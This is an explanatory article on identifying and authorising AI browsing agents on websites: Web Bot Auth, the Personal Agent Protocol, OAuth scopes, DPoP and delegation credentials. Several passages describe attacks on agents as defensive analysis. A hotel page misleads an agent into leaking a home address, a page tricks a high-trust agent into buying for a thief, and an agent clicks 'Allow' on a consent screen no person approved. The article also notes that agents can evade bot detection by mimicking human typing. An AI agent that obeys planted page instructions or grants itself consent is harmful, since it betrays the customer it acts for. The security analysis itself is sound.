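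The request that agents identify themselves is much easier to defend than the ban. A shop that knows an agent is present can ask the customer to confirm an expensive order, or investigate a complaint knowing that software placed the order. Neither takes anything away from the customer. But Amazon's terms combine the request with the ban, so an agent that identifies itself helps Amazon enforce the ban.

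### How an agent can identify itself

The simplest way to identify an agent is by name in the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends with its requests. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use this string to show when Comet's agent was active. The browser's maker chooses the text. Chrome's string also contains the names of Mozilla and Safari, because some older sites sent their better pages only to browsers they recognised. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built on the same code as Chrome, often give Chrome's name for similar reasons. So Comet's use of Chrome's name doesn't by itself show wrongdoing. Perplexity's position is harder to excuse after August 2025, when Amazon had asked it directly to label the agent.

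A declared name is useful only if it is accurate, and a thief's program can identify itself as Comet just as Comet can identify itself as Chrome. A site can check the name against a list of network addresses that the provider publishes. This works for cloud browsers if the provider keeps the list up to date and doesn't share the addresses with anyone else, but it doesn't work for an agent on a home connection.

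Web Bot Auth replaces the address list with a cryptographic signature. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted it, building on an existing internet standard for signing web requests. The provider creates a key pair, keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website. Suppose a cloud browser asks the utility for its billing page. The provider's software attaches a signature to the request, which in simplified form is:

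signature = Sign(provider's private key, utility's host name ‖ time created ‖ time of expiry ‖ key identifier)

The request also includes the location of the public key. The utility, or a security company working for it, fetches that key and checks that the signature is valid and hasn't expired. The provider's signature covers the host name, so a signature made for the utility can't be used at a bank. If it covers nothing else about the request, someone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the utility until it expired. Encryption between the browser and the site makes copying difficult, and a site can also require a number that works only once.

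A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the provider's private key. That is good evidence that it came from, say, OpenAI's cloud browser, which already signs its requests, but not that the browser is safe. Any company, including a dishonest one, can publish a key and sign with it.

The signature also doesn't identify the customer. The utility knows the account from the session cookie and the provider from the signature, but it can't tell from either whether the account holder sent the agent. A thief who types a stolen password and code into the same cloud browser gets the same valid signature. Even if the right customer sent the agent, the signature doesn't show what they asked it to do.

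Signing is harder for agents like Comet that run on customers' computers. If Perplexity put one private key into every copy of the browser, somebody would soon extract it. Perplexity could instead sign requests with the key on its own servers, but it would then need a way to recognise genuine copies of Comet. The browser would also have to distinguish the agent's clicks from the customer's, since both use the same window and session.

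### Why agents have reasons to stay anonymous

If agents identify themselves with a signature, a site can set different rules for each one. It might let one provider's agent read product pages but not enter accounts, or block it entirely. This is the main reason for a provider not to sign. An agent that identifies itself to Amazon loses access to the accounts where it was supposed to shop, and the provider's customers may switch to an agent that works.

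Agents that don't identify themselves often go undetected. Cloudflare's bot detection missed most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Better detectors will probably catch more, but developers can then make their agents type and move the mouse more like people with little effort. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also weakens one legal reason for agents to identify themselves, because Perplexity had refused to identify its agent and the court still thought the company was unlikely to have broken the hacking laws.

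AI companies also have reasons to identify their agents. A large company has a reputation to protect and may want to make deals with the shops it would otherwise be deceiving. In the letter, Kaba invited AI companies to talk to Amazon but made clear that Amazon would decide what agents could do in its store. An agent that runs in a data centre reveals less by signing its requests, because the site can often guess what it is from its IP address.

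Sites could encourage agents to identify themselves by treating those that do better than those that don't. A utility has less reason than Amazon to keep agents out, since it doesn't sell sponsored products on its billing pages. It could let a signed agent skip the CAPTCHA and download bills, but block it from the page for changing bank details. The utility would then know which company to contact if something went wrong. But it would still have only the provider's word that the customer had sent the agent. A sign-in standard for agents, such as the Personal Agent Protocol announced after the Muse block, would need to give the utility a way to verify this.

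## The Personal Agent Protocol, a sign-in designed for agents

The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy" for short, has customers sign in on a company's own page and choose there what their agent may do. The company learns the agent's permissions from the customer rather than from the agent. Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses, announced the protocol with several partners on October 6, 2026, about two weeks after Amazon blocked Muse. Much of its security comes from OAuth, an older standard that many sites use to give apps access to an account.

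### How OAuth replaces the password

*AAuth* (2026), a draft standard for agents, traces OAuth to people's bad habit of giving web apps their passwords so that the apps could fetch their data from other sites.

Suppose a home-energy app needs to read a customer's utility bills. With OAuth, the app sends the customer's browser to the utility's login page, along with the app's identity and the scopes it requests, such as permission to read bills. The customer logs in with the password and six-digit code. The utility shows a consent screen that lists the scopes. If the customer agrees, the utility sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code in the web address, and the app's server exchanges that code for an access token. The app attaches the token to every later request.

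The utility puts a single-use code in the address instead of the token because browsers keep addresses in their history and servers write them to logs. A copy of the code found there later won't work.

The app never receives the password, and its token covers only the scopes on the consent screen. If the app tries to change the tariff with a token for reading bills, the utility's server rejects the request. This is valuable with agents because the rejection doesn't depend on a model's output. Access tokens usually expire within minutes or hours. For longer access, the utility also issues a refresh token, which the app exchanges for new access tokens until the customer withdraws permission.

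With OAuth, an app's developer normally registers the app with each site beforehand and looks up the available scopes in the site's documentation. A personal agent may arrive at a utility its maker has never heard of, so the Personal Agent Protocol adds ways for the agent to find the sign-in and identify itself. It also extends the customer's permissions to ordinary web pages.

### Fetching the invoice

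The agent first looks for a file called poppy.json at a fixed location on the utility's website. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a guide on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes the file in version 1.0, which Sierra released on November 13. The file lists the company's name, the scopes that agents can request, the company's programming interfaces and the address of its own agent, if it has one.

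The login server may be at a different address from the website. Personal Agent Protocol's home page, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, gives an example in which the agent checks that the login server's settings list the company's domain. Without this check, a dishonest site could name another company's real login server in its own file, let the customer log in there, and collect the token when the agent tried to use it. The check doesn't stop a dishonest site from running a fake login server, so the customer still has to avoid fake login pages.

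The agent then starts a guest session, in which it can ask about tariffs without signing in. The utility can already tell whose agent it is. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes the software company Datalayer's implementation of the first draft, in which the agent has its own keys and signs its request for a session. The agent also uses a different ID for the user at each company, so the utility and a shop can't match their records through the IDs. The agent's provider can still see what the user does at both.

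To get the invoice, the agent gives the user a link to the utility's sign-in page. The user opens the link on a phone, logs in with the password and code, and agrees to let the agent read bills. The agent receives its tokens and downloads the invoice. It can fetch the next one without a new login, because signing in gives it "lasting access" until the user or the company revokes it.

The utility chooses how the agent gets the invoice. The most direct way is a programming interface (API), which lets the agent request and receive the file without reading a page or clicking anything. The utility can also let the agent browse its website or talk to the utility's own AI agent. In that conversation, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking, and the user can take part directly.

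A conversation is a roundabout way to get an invoice, but it could help with a disputed bill, and it also benefits Sierra's business. *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) announced that Sierra was raising $1.75 billion to build agents of this kind and that it charges for outcomes, including "a subscriber saved". If a company agent's maker earns money by keeping subscribers, the agent may not make it easy for a customer's agent to cancel.

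### From two permissions to many

The first draft, published on October 9, had two scopes, read and write. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker of the project, described these as the only ones for now. Read access would have been enough for the invoice. But a customer who wanted an agent to submit a meter reading would have had to grant write access, which might also have let the agent change the bank details.

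In version 1.0, each company defines its own scopes. The specification's example is a shop with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and managing saved addresses. A utility could let agents read bills and submit meter readings but offer no scope for bank details.

Each scope comes with a short description of what it allows and when an agent needs it. According to the shop's description of the address scope, for example, an agent doesn't need that scope to enter an address at checkout. These descriptions should help a well-behaved agent ask for less access. The file can also label a scope as involving personal data or irreversible changes, and an agent's software could use these labels to warn the user.

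The scopes can still be too broad. In the specification's example, one scope covers both seeing and changing saved addresses, so an agent that only needs to look up an address could also redirect future parcels. A scope for reading bills would probably cover several years of bills, even if the user wanted the agent to read only one. Version 1.0 apparently also lets a company save itself work by defining a single scope for everything.

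### Where the second factor goes

When the user signs in on the utility's own page, MFA happens between the user's device and the utility, without involving the model or the cloud browser. The login comes from a phone and network familiar to the utility, the user's password manager can check the page's address, and a passkey works normally.

These advantages depend on the user opening the page in their own browser. If the agent opened it in the cloud browser and asked the user to take over, the password and code would again pass through the provider's computer.

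If an agent works in the user's own browser and the user is already logged in to the utility, the agent might be able to open the consent screen and click "Allow" itself. The utility would then record a consent that no person had given. The utility could prevent this by requiring fresh proof of identity before it accepts the consent, such as a fingerprint or a code from a device that the agent can't read.

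The protocol also lets companies accept a weaker kind of sign-in, which Datalayer calls Mediated Sign-In. The agent's provider collects whatever the company asks for, such as an email address and password, and signs in for the user. If the utility requires a six-digit code, the user would presumably give that to the provider too. Charles says that in Datalayer's version these details never reach a model, much as with ChatGPT's sign-in form, but the provider's software still handles them. A passkey wouldn't work this way, because the user has nothing to type.

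Mediated sign-in improves on credential filling if the provider deletes the password afterwards and keeps only the token. But poppy.md describes this option as using credentials "already set up with the agent", which suggests that some providers will store them. Mediated sign-in also gets customers used to entering passwords on another company's form, as Sofort's customers did. A utility can refuse such sign-ins, or accept them but grant fewer scopes than it would to someone who signs in on its own page.

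After either kind of sign-in, the agent can return without another factor. If the agent later asks for something more sensitive, the utility can send the user back to its own page for step-up authentication.

### From a token to a web page

Programs send a token with each API request, but websites recognise logged-in visitors by their cookies. For an agent to use the utility's web pages, something has to exchange the token for a cookie that keeps the token's limited permission rather than granting a full login.

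According to the Personal Agent Protocol home page, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company then sets its own cookie and applies the user's permissions "on each page". Version 1.0 has a separate scope for this, so a user can let an agent read bills through the API without letting it use the website while signed in.

Moros (2026), in *Browser Session Establishment Using OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange and Short-Lived Authorization Codes*, works out a general way to do this. It isn't part of the Personal Agent Protocol, but it shows what the step involves. Applied to the invoice, it would go roughly as follows:

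1. The agent provider's server proves to the utility which user it is acting for. The utility creates an access token, keeps it on its own server and returns a random code that refers to it.
2. The cloud browser opens the utility's website with the code in the address, and the page immediately sends the code back to the utility.
3. The utility looks up the token and deletes the code. It creates a session that has the token's permissions and sends the browser a cookie for that session.

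The code should expire after 60 seconds, and Moros allows no more than 120. It has at least 128 random bits, so nobody can guess it in that time. In Moros's example, the cookie lasts 30 minutes.

The cloud browser now has an ordinary-looking cookie, but the record it points to on the utility's server is different. After a normal login, the record shows that the customer is present and may do anything, whereas this one shows that an agent is present and may only read bills. When the agent clicks "Change tariff", the utility's software has to check the record and refuse the request.

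The protocol can't make the utility do this. Most consumer websites have had only one kind of logged-in visitor, so their pages may check whether a visitor is logged in without checking what that visitor is allowed to do. To support limited sessions, the utility has to add a check to every page and button that changes something, including old ones that its staff have forgotten. If it misses the form for changing bank details, an agent with permission only to read bills can change those details. An API is safer in this respect because it contains only the functions that the utility decided to offer.

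### Compared with a copied cookie

If the customer copies a cookie from their own browser, the utility sees the session move to a data centre and may cancel it as stolen. With the protocol, the utility knows which customer gave permission, which provider's agent is using it and which scopes apply. It can also record the agent's actions separately from the customer's.

A copied cookie also gives whoever holds it the whole account. A stolen token gives a thief at most the agent's scopes, and usually not even that, because the protocol ties tokens to a key through a method called DPoP. With each request, the agent sends a new proof, which in simplified form is:

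proof = Sign(agent's private key, type of request ‖ address ‖ time ‖ unique number ‖ hash of the token)

The utility checks the signature and rejects a proof it has already seen. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce new proofs without the private key. Datalayer's implementation makes an exception for interfaces that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to other software. Anyone who has a token for one of these interfaces can use it, but only at one server. The cookie for web pages may have the same weakness, but losing it is still safer than losing a copy of the customer's own cookie, provided that the utility enforces the scopes.

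The customer ends the agent's access by revoking its permission at the utility. The customer doesn't have to change the password, replace the TOTP seed or log out other devices, and any other agents keep working.

However, the agent may not stop immediately. The session token is a signed statement that the utility's servers can check without consulting a central record. This is fast, but a server may accept a token after the customer has revoked the permission behind it. The protocol limits the delay by making these tokens short-lived. Moros's draft accepts a similar delay and recommends that tokens last 15 to 60 minutes. The utility also has to end any web session it created from the token, or the session's cookie could keep working after the agent has lost access to the API.

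Customers also have to remember that they gave permission. European banks must ask customers to authenticate again every 180 days for a budgeting app to keep its access. No such limit appears on the protocol's home page, though a utility could add one itself.

### Consent that nobody reads

In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, so that "the default effectively becomes the standard." This seems right, given how readily people approve login prompts.

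The agent's maker also has a reason to request more access than the task needs. An agent that asks only to read bills will have to interrupt the user with another request when they want to submit a meter reading, so one that asks for everything at the start will seem more convenient. The utility can counter this by leaving every scope except the necessary one switched off, but a company that wants agents to buy things may prefer to leave them on.

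The consent screen lets a user refuse write access and still get the invoice, whereas a 1Password prompt covers a login to the whole account. A user who approves the screen without reading it carefully can give the agent broad access for months, though the utility can at least see that it is an agent.

A second approval for important actions would help users who don't read the first. Datalayer's software supports an extension called Operations, in which the company proposes a specific action, such as a change to a particular tariff. The user approves that exact version, and the company carries it out at most once. If any detail changes, the user has to approve the new version. European banks similarly tie an approval to one payment. But Park lists signed approvals and payments tied to an approval among the features still on the protocol's roadmap in November.

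### Valid tokens and misled agents

OAuth stops an app from exceeding its permissions, but it doesn't check whether the app is using those permissions for the customer. If a hotel's page misleads an agent that has permission to read utility bills, the agent can use its valid token to fetch a bill and then enter the customer's home address on the hotel's page. DPoP doesn't help, because the agent has the key and signs the request. The utility sees an authorised agent reading a bill, which the customer allowed.

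The agent could do much less damage than with a full login, but the utility can't prevent the leak because it can't see the hotel's page. The agent's provider could help by making the token available only during tasks that involve the utility.

When something goes wrong, the protocol makes it easier to find out which agent was responsible but doesn't settle who pays. As Neely puts it, a protocol can establish who is allowed in but not "who answers when the agent gets it wrong."

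### Who has adopted it

The launch partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Three days later Sierra announced 35 more design partners, including OpenAI, Cloudflare, Mastercard and Visa, and by mid-November there were more than 100. The announcements didn't name Anthropic, Google or Amazon when poppy.md checked them on October 11.

A company can be a design partner before its customers can use the protocol. When Sierra released version 1.0, it named three companies that were adopting the protocol, and Park found them at different stages. Customers of Mercury, which offers banking services, can have an agent check balances and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after they pass the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and retrieve a booking with its reservation code and the passenger's surname, but was still working on purchases inside the conversation.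 Synchrony, a consumer lender, was only exploring how it might use the protocol.

Two decisions by large platforms have probably done more for adoption. Shopify now publishes the file automatically for every shop it hosts, and Meta has turned on the protocol for all users of Muse, which looks for the file on every site it visits. Lane (2026) makes this point in the title *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. The same approach could work for small utilities if the firms that run their billing websites added an agent sign-in for all their clients at once.

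Lane counts four drafts in a month, and the speed has caused some confusion. On November 17, Park checked the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury. All four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only the new version couldn't have used any of them.

Most sites have no such file, so the agent has to log in as the user or give up. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Muse can fill in forms on ordinary websites as a person would, though the analyst Kaziukėnas expects most site operators to block agents that do this. Sierra is preparing for such sites too. A week before it released version 1.0, it bought Anon, whose software helps companies' agents sign in to websites that have no API (Mason, 2026, *Sierra acquires Anon*).

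*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes an option that takes less work for sites that would otherwise have to block agents or build OAuth access. The site publishes a file stating what agents may do on its pages, modelled on the robots.txt file that gives search engines similar instructions. A small utility could write one in an afternoon. But the file provides no sign-in and relies on agents to obey it, so it wouldn't restrain an agent misled by a hidden instruction.

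### Other protocols, other questions

Companies have announced many agent protocols, not all of which compete. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) sorts them by purpose. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth are used to check whether a request really comes from a particular agent. MCP and Google's Agent2Agent carry requests between programs. The Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and several retailers, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, cover shopping and payment. A shop might therefore need several. Dina (2026) notes in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's protocol.

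Few protocols besides Poppy address whether the customer has allowed this agent to use the account, and for what. The closest is the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol. Decagon, another maker of customer-service agents, announced it with a partner on the same day as Poppy. Decagon has since joined Poppy's working group, so the two protocols may merge. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a later draft, describes AAuth, which also covers agents' permissions but builds on signed web requests.

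A token that the utility issues under Poppy is meant for the utility. If the user's agent passes part of a task to another company's agent, that second agent needs some other proof of what the user agreed to.

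## Signed credentials that prove whom an agent acts for

Under the Personal Agent Protocol, the utility issues the agent's token after the customer signs in on the utility's page. The customer could instead sign a statement that names the agent and lists what it may do. Any site or other agent could then check the statement. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) describes how such a design would work but reports no implementation or tests.

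### What the utility has to check

South and colleagues want sites to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do. Signed web requests and session cookies don't show what the person has allowed the agent to do.

The design extends OpenID Connect, the "Sign in with Google" standard, and uses three signed tokens. The login provider, such as Google, issues an ID token for the user, as it does today. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two tokens and lists what the agent may do.

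A site may need information about an agent's limits as well as its identity. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that uses a doctor's ordinary login to access a medical portal. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use everything. With information about the agent's limit, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

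To set this up, the user logs in to the login provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The user gives the password and second factor to the login provider, not the agent, and the utility relies on the provider's check of them.

For the invoice errand, the delegation credential might contain the following:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Signature | Made with the customer's private key |
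| Customer | Hash of the customer's ID token |
| Holder | Hash of the agent's ID token, which names its provider and public key |
| Site | The utility's domain only |
| Scope | Find and download the September 2026 invoice; nothing else |
| Validity | 1 October 2026, 09:00, to 2 October 2026, 09:00 |
| Revocation | An address where the utility can check whether the customer has withdrawn permission |
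| Audit | An address for reporting what the agent did |

The utility checks the signatures, the hashes, the dates and the revocation address. It should also require proof, as DPoP does, that the agent has the private key matching its ID token. Then it lets the agent download the invoice. The utility also has to know which account belongs to the person in the ID token, so the customer would probably have to link the account to that identity once beforehand.

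The credential could also help settle disputes. Under the law of agency, a person can be responsible for what a representative does if a reasonable outsider would think the person had authorised it. It is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents. With a signed credential, the utility doesn't have to judge by appearances. If it lets the agent change the tariff with the credential above, the utility is at least partly at fault, because it should have refused.

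### From a sentence to an enforceable rule

Few people would fill in such a table themselves. South and colleagues suggest that the user write a plain sentence, such as "get my September electricity bill and don't change anything", and that a language model convert it into a structured rule. Once the user has reviewed and approved the rule, ordinary software checks each request against it, so a hidden instruction that the agent reads later can't widen the rule.

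They recommend limiting resources, such as documents and functions, more than tasks, because software can easily check whether a document is the September invoice, but not whether a particular click is part of "sorting out my bills".

South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle mistakes in a rule the model writes, and that an attacker could trick the model into writing one that is too broad. Rules also become outdated. If the utility started printing hourly electricity use on its bills, permission to read a bill would also let an agent infer when the household was at home.

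Even a correct rule can lose some of its limits when a system turns it into a credential. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential for sending mail. The mail service can verify that credential perfectly and still let the agent write to Bob. To rule this out, they require that

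α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the rule the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks would let an agent do. The function α translates those actions into the rule's terms, and the result must lie within ⟦P⟧, the set of actions the rule allows. If the utility recognises only a general permission to read bills, the customer's September rule fails this test, because the agent could also download five years of older bills. Either the utility or some software between it and the agent has to check the date.

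A rule can also allow too much because the agent chose an intrusive way of doing the task. If the agent searches the user's email for the invoice when it could get it from the billing page, it gets more access than the task needs, even if it asks for only the permissions the search requires. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent first look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none.

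### Session keys for more and less trusted agents

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built and tested a simpler system. The user assigns each agent a high, medium or low level of trust. A separate server called Auth then issues a session key, a secret shared by the agent and the website. The key works for two hours from first use for a high-trust agent, one hour for medium trust and five minutes for low trust. It also has a final deadline of one day, 12 hours or six hours, respectively.

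The login goes as follows:

1. The user asks Auth for a key for an agent at a given trust level. Auth creates the key but returns only its identifier, which the user passes to the agent.
2. The agent asks Auth for the key itself. Auth checks that the agent belongs to the right group and hands over the key once. It refuses any repeat request.
3. The website displays a 32-digit random number. The agent computes HMAC(session key, random number) and submits the result with the key's identifier.
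4. The website gets the same key from Auth, repeats the calculation and admits the agent if the results match.

An authenticator app does a similar calculation with the time instead of a random number.

After the login, the website applies the user's settings for that agent. In one test, a low-trust agent could read the user's email address, but the website refused its request for the phone number. A high-trust agent could use the stored address, phone number and card details to make a mock purchase.

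Kim and Kim ran each test five times. Every agent with the right key got in, and every attempt that used a wrong key, came from the wrong group or repeated an earlier request failed. All sessions ended on time. Five runs would be too few to judge a language model, but ordinary software makes these decisions and should make them the same way every time. More importantly, no test involved an attacker misleading an authorised agent. If a web page tricked a high-trust agent into buying something for a thief, the agent would still pass every check.

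Agents took an average of 127 to 140 seconds to start up, log in and retrieve the permitted data. Agents that Auth refused still ran for about 99 seconds, so most of the time probably passed before the login. The agents used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and Kim and Kim attribute the differences in time between trust levels to the model rather than the access checks. Everything ran on one supercomputer, so the times exclude internet delays. A two-minute wait is slow for someone who needs an invoice right away, but hardly matters for a task that runs overnight.

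A trust level applies to an agent across all its tasks. If a user gives an agent high trust so that it can pay a bill, the agent gets the same two hours of access when it only needs to download a bill. The kind of credential that South and colleagues propose can change with each task, but someone then has to write and check it each time.

The website also has to trust the Auth server. Kim and Kim suggest that a household or a school could run its own to avoid depending on a large cloud company. But a utility would then have to decide whether to trust thousands of small servers, whereas many sites already accept logins from a few large providers.

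### Permission given months earlier

OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that agents often act long after consent is given. Suppose a customer allows an agent in January to pay electricity bills of up to €100. By June the customer has moved out, but the utility is still billing them by mistake. The agent pays the bill because the credential is still valid and the amount is under the limit.

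South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for decisions that the original permission doesn't cover. The agent asks the login provider for approval, and the provider sends the request to the user's phone with a message describing the action. The agent can continue with other work while it waits. The user is therefore asked about a tariff change just before it happens rather than at login.

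Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of actions agents take. South acknowledges that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. The OpenID paper therefore suggests setting limits in advance and asking the user only about unusual or risky requests. But software may not flag a €90 payment for an empty flat as unusual.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

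A customer's agent might send the invoice to another company's agent to check for overcharging, and that agent might ask a third to compare tariffs. If the third agent asks the utility for the customer's electricity use, the utility needs proof that the permission originally came from the customer. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove this for the third or fourth agent in a chain. In a survey they cite, only 24.4% of organisations said they could see all communication between agents.

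Each agent should be able to pass on only permissions it has. One way to ensure this is to have every agent request a narrower token from a central server before it involves another agent. The server can easily enforce the limits and cancel tokens, but each request takes time.

Another way is to use tokens that their holders can narrow without contacting a server. In one such format, called a macaroon, the utility starts with a secret key and computes a value for the token. Each agent that adds a limit uses the previous value as the key for the next calculation:

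s₀ = HMAC(utility's secret key, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "September only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "electricity use only")

The second agent passes on s₂ and the list of limits, but not s₁. The third agent can add another limit, but to remove "electricity use only" it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The utility has the secret key, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check the result.

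This prevents any one agent from exceeding its permission, but several agents can exceed the user's limit together. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows one purchase. The user's agent gives two helpers permission to buy one item each, and both do. Two agents could likewise each pay the same €84 invoice. To prevent this, a shared record has to reserve the payment for one agent before the other can act.

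Retries cause a similar problem. If an agent gets no answer after paying, it can try again with the same reference number so that the utility recognises the duplicate. An ordinary program would do that, but an AI agent may change its plan and pay by card instead of bank transfer, and the utility may not recognise the second payment as a retry.

Cancelling permissions along the chain is harder still. If the customer withdraws the first agent's permission, the narrower tokens it has already passed on may keep working until they expire. South calls this "largely unsolved". The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework would let a login provider tell sites about a withdrawal almost immediately, but it helps only if the sites receive those messages and act on them. South also suggests limiting how many times a token works, so that a single-use token for downloading an invoice would stop working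 after the download.

It isn't always clear what withdrawing authorisation should cancel. If two people in a household have each authorised the same bill-checking agent, it should presumably keep its access when only one of them withdraws. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that follows this rule. They also point out that revocation can block future downloads but can't recall an invoice the agent has already sent or, by itself, stop a payment the utility is already processing.

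### The FIDO Alliance's working group

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group on April 28, 2026, to work on these problems. The group will develop ways for users to authorise agents without exposing their credentials, and for services to verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated user within set limits. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs come from Amazon, Google and Okta, which sells login software. Although Amazon is helping to lead the work, it reportedly plans to keep agents from two of the other companies out of its store.

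A separate group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is working on payments. It starts from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Under AP2, the user's instruction becomes a signed record called an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds a suitable item, the user signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. If the user authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the user's conditions.

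According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the authentication group plans to produce technical extensions, profiles, architectural frameworks and best practices. This work was still in progress in September 2026, according to McConvey's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026). Later that month, the Alliance's chief executive, Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who was behind an agent's transaction.

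The group's membership may matter more than its technical starting point, because a delegation credential is useful only if both the agent's provider and the website accept it. FIDO has already persuaded rival companies to support passkeys. But Amazon could still refuse agents that use a common format.

### Does a valid credential show what the user wanted?

Otsuka and colleagues think that a cryptographically correct action may not be the intended one. Secure hardware can prove that the agent is running the right code, and a signature can prove that it had permission to read a file. Both proofs remain correct even when a web page tricks the agent into sending that file to a thief.

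This objection is right, but it applies to relying on credentials alone. South and colleagues reply that even a tricked agent can do only what its permissions allow, and they never claim that a credential can reveal an agent's motives. With the one-invoice credential, a hijacked agent could do no more at the utility than download the September invoice, which the customer wanted anyway. It could still leak the customer's home address from the invoice, as it could with a Personal Agent Protocol token.

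European banks don't need to know why a customer approved a payment, because each approval is valid for only one payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called SUDP that uses the same idea. The user approves a standard description of a single operation. A separate program holds the login and carries out only that operation, so the agent never has a credential it could use for anything else.

This works well for a payment or a tariff change, where the important details fit on a phone screen, but badly for "find me a cheaper tariff", because the user can't list the right steps in advance. Signing that instruction would prove that the user gave it, but the utility still couldn't tell whether reading three years of electricity use was a sensible way to carry it out. If a misled agent drafts the description that the user signs, the signature may only make the mistake look authorized.

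Otsuka and colleagues discuss checking an agent's behaviour directly through behavioural contracts, which attach rules to the agent's identity and stop it if it breaks one. They doubt that such checks can establish intent, because an agent can follow every rule and still pursue the wrong goal. Controls on where information goes seem more promising for the stolen invoice. SPIDES, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, labels information from web pages and checks the labels before the agent types or clicks. If the software had marked the home address as belonging to the utility account, it could block the agent from typing the address into a hotel's search box, whether the agent had been tricked or had made a mistake.

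### The privacy cost of traceability

Records that trace each action to an agent and a person help people investigate mistakes, but they can also show what that person does across the web. South and colleagues warn that a login provider involved in every delegation could see which services a user's agents visit and use this to build a profile of the user. Using a different identifier at each site, as the Personal Agent Protocol does, doesn't stop the login provider from building that profile.

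Their alternative is a verifiable credential, which the user or agent holds and presents directly. The holder can reveal only the facts a site needs, such as that the user is over 18. A zero-knowledge proof can prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. Otsuka and colleagues reply that these methods hide a credential's contents, but not when someone checked it or for which site. In one analysis they cite, companies had 144 machine identities for every human one. With that many, the pattern of checks alone could reveal a lot about how a company works.

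Investigators need to connect events, and privacy depends on keeping them separate, so some conflict is unavoidable. How much this matters depends on the site. A utility, for example, already knows its customer's name, address and payment history. A record that a particular agent downloaded the September invoice adds little to that and helps the customer if something goes wrong.

Requiring a delegation credential would do much more harm on sites that people can now read without logging in. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces reserved for verified people could also admit agents linked to those people. If a health forum did this for reading as well as posting, someone who sent an agent to look up a symptom would leave a record tied to their identity. Otsuka and colleagues add that strict requirements favour large companies over hobbyists and open-source projects that can't manage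 credentials for their agents. Both are good reasons to require a delegation credential only where a site would ask a person to log in.

*EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance sees the European Union's digital identity wallets as part of the foundation for trust in agents. Such a wallet could let people reveal less about themselves, but a utility doesn't need a government-backed identity to release a bill to an existing customer. An account number linked to the customer's key would be enough. If the credential also lasted only an hour and worked once, the utility could do without the revocation address, so the login provider wouldn't learn when the agent had used the credential.
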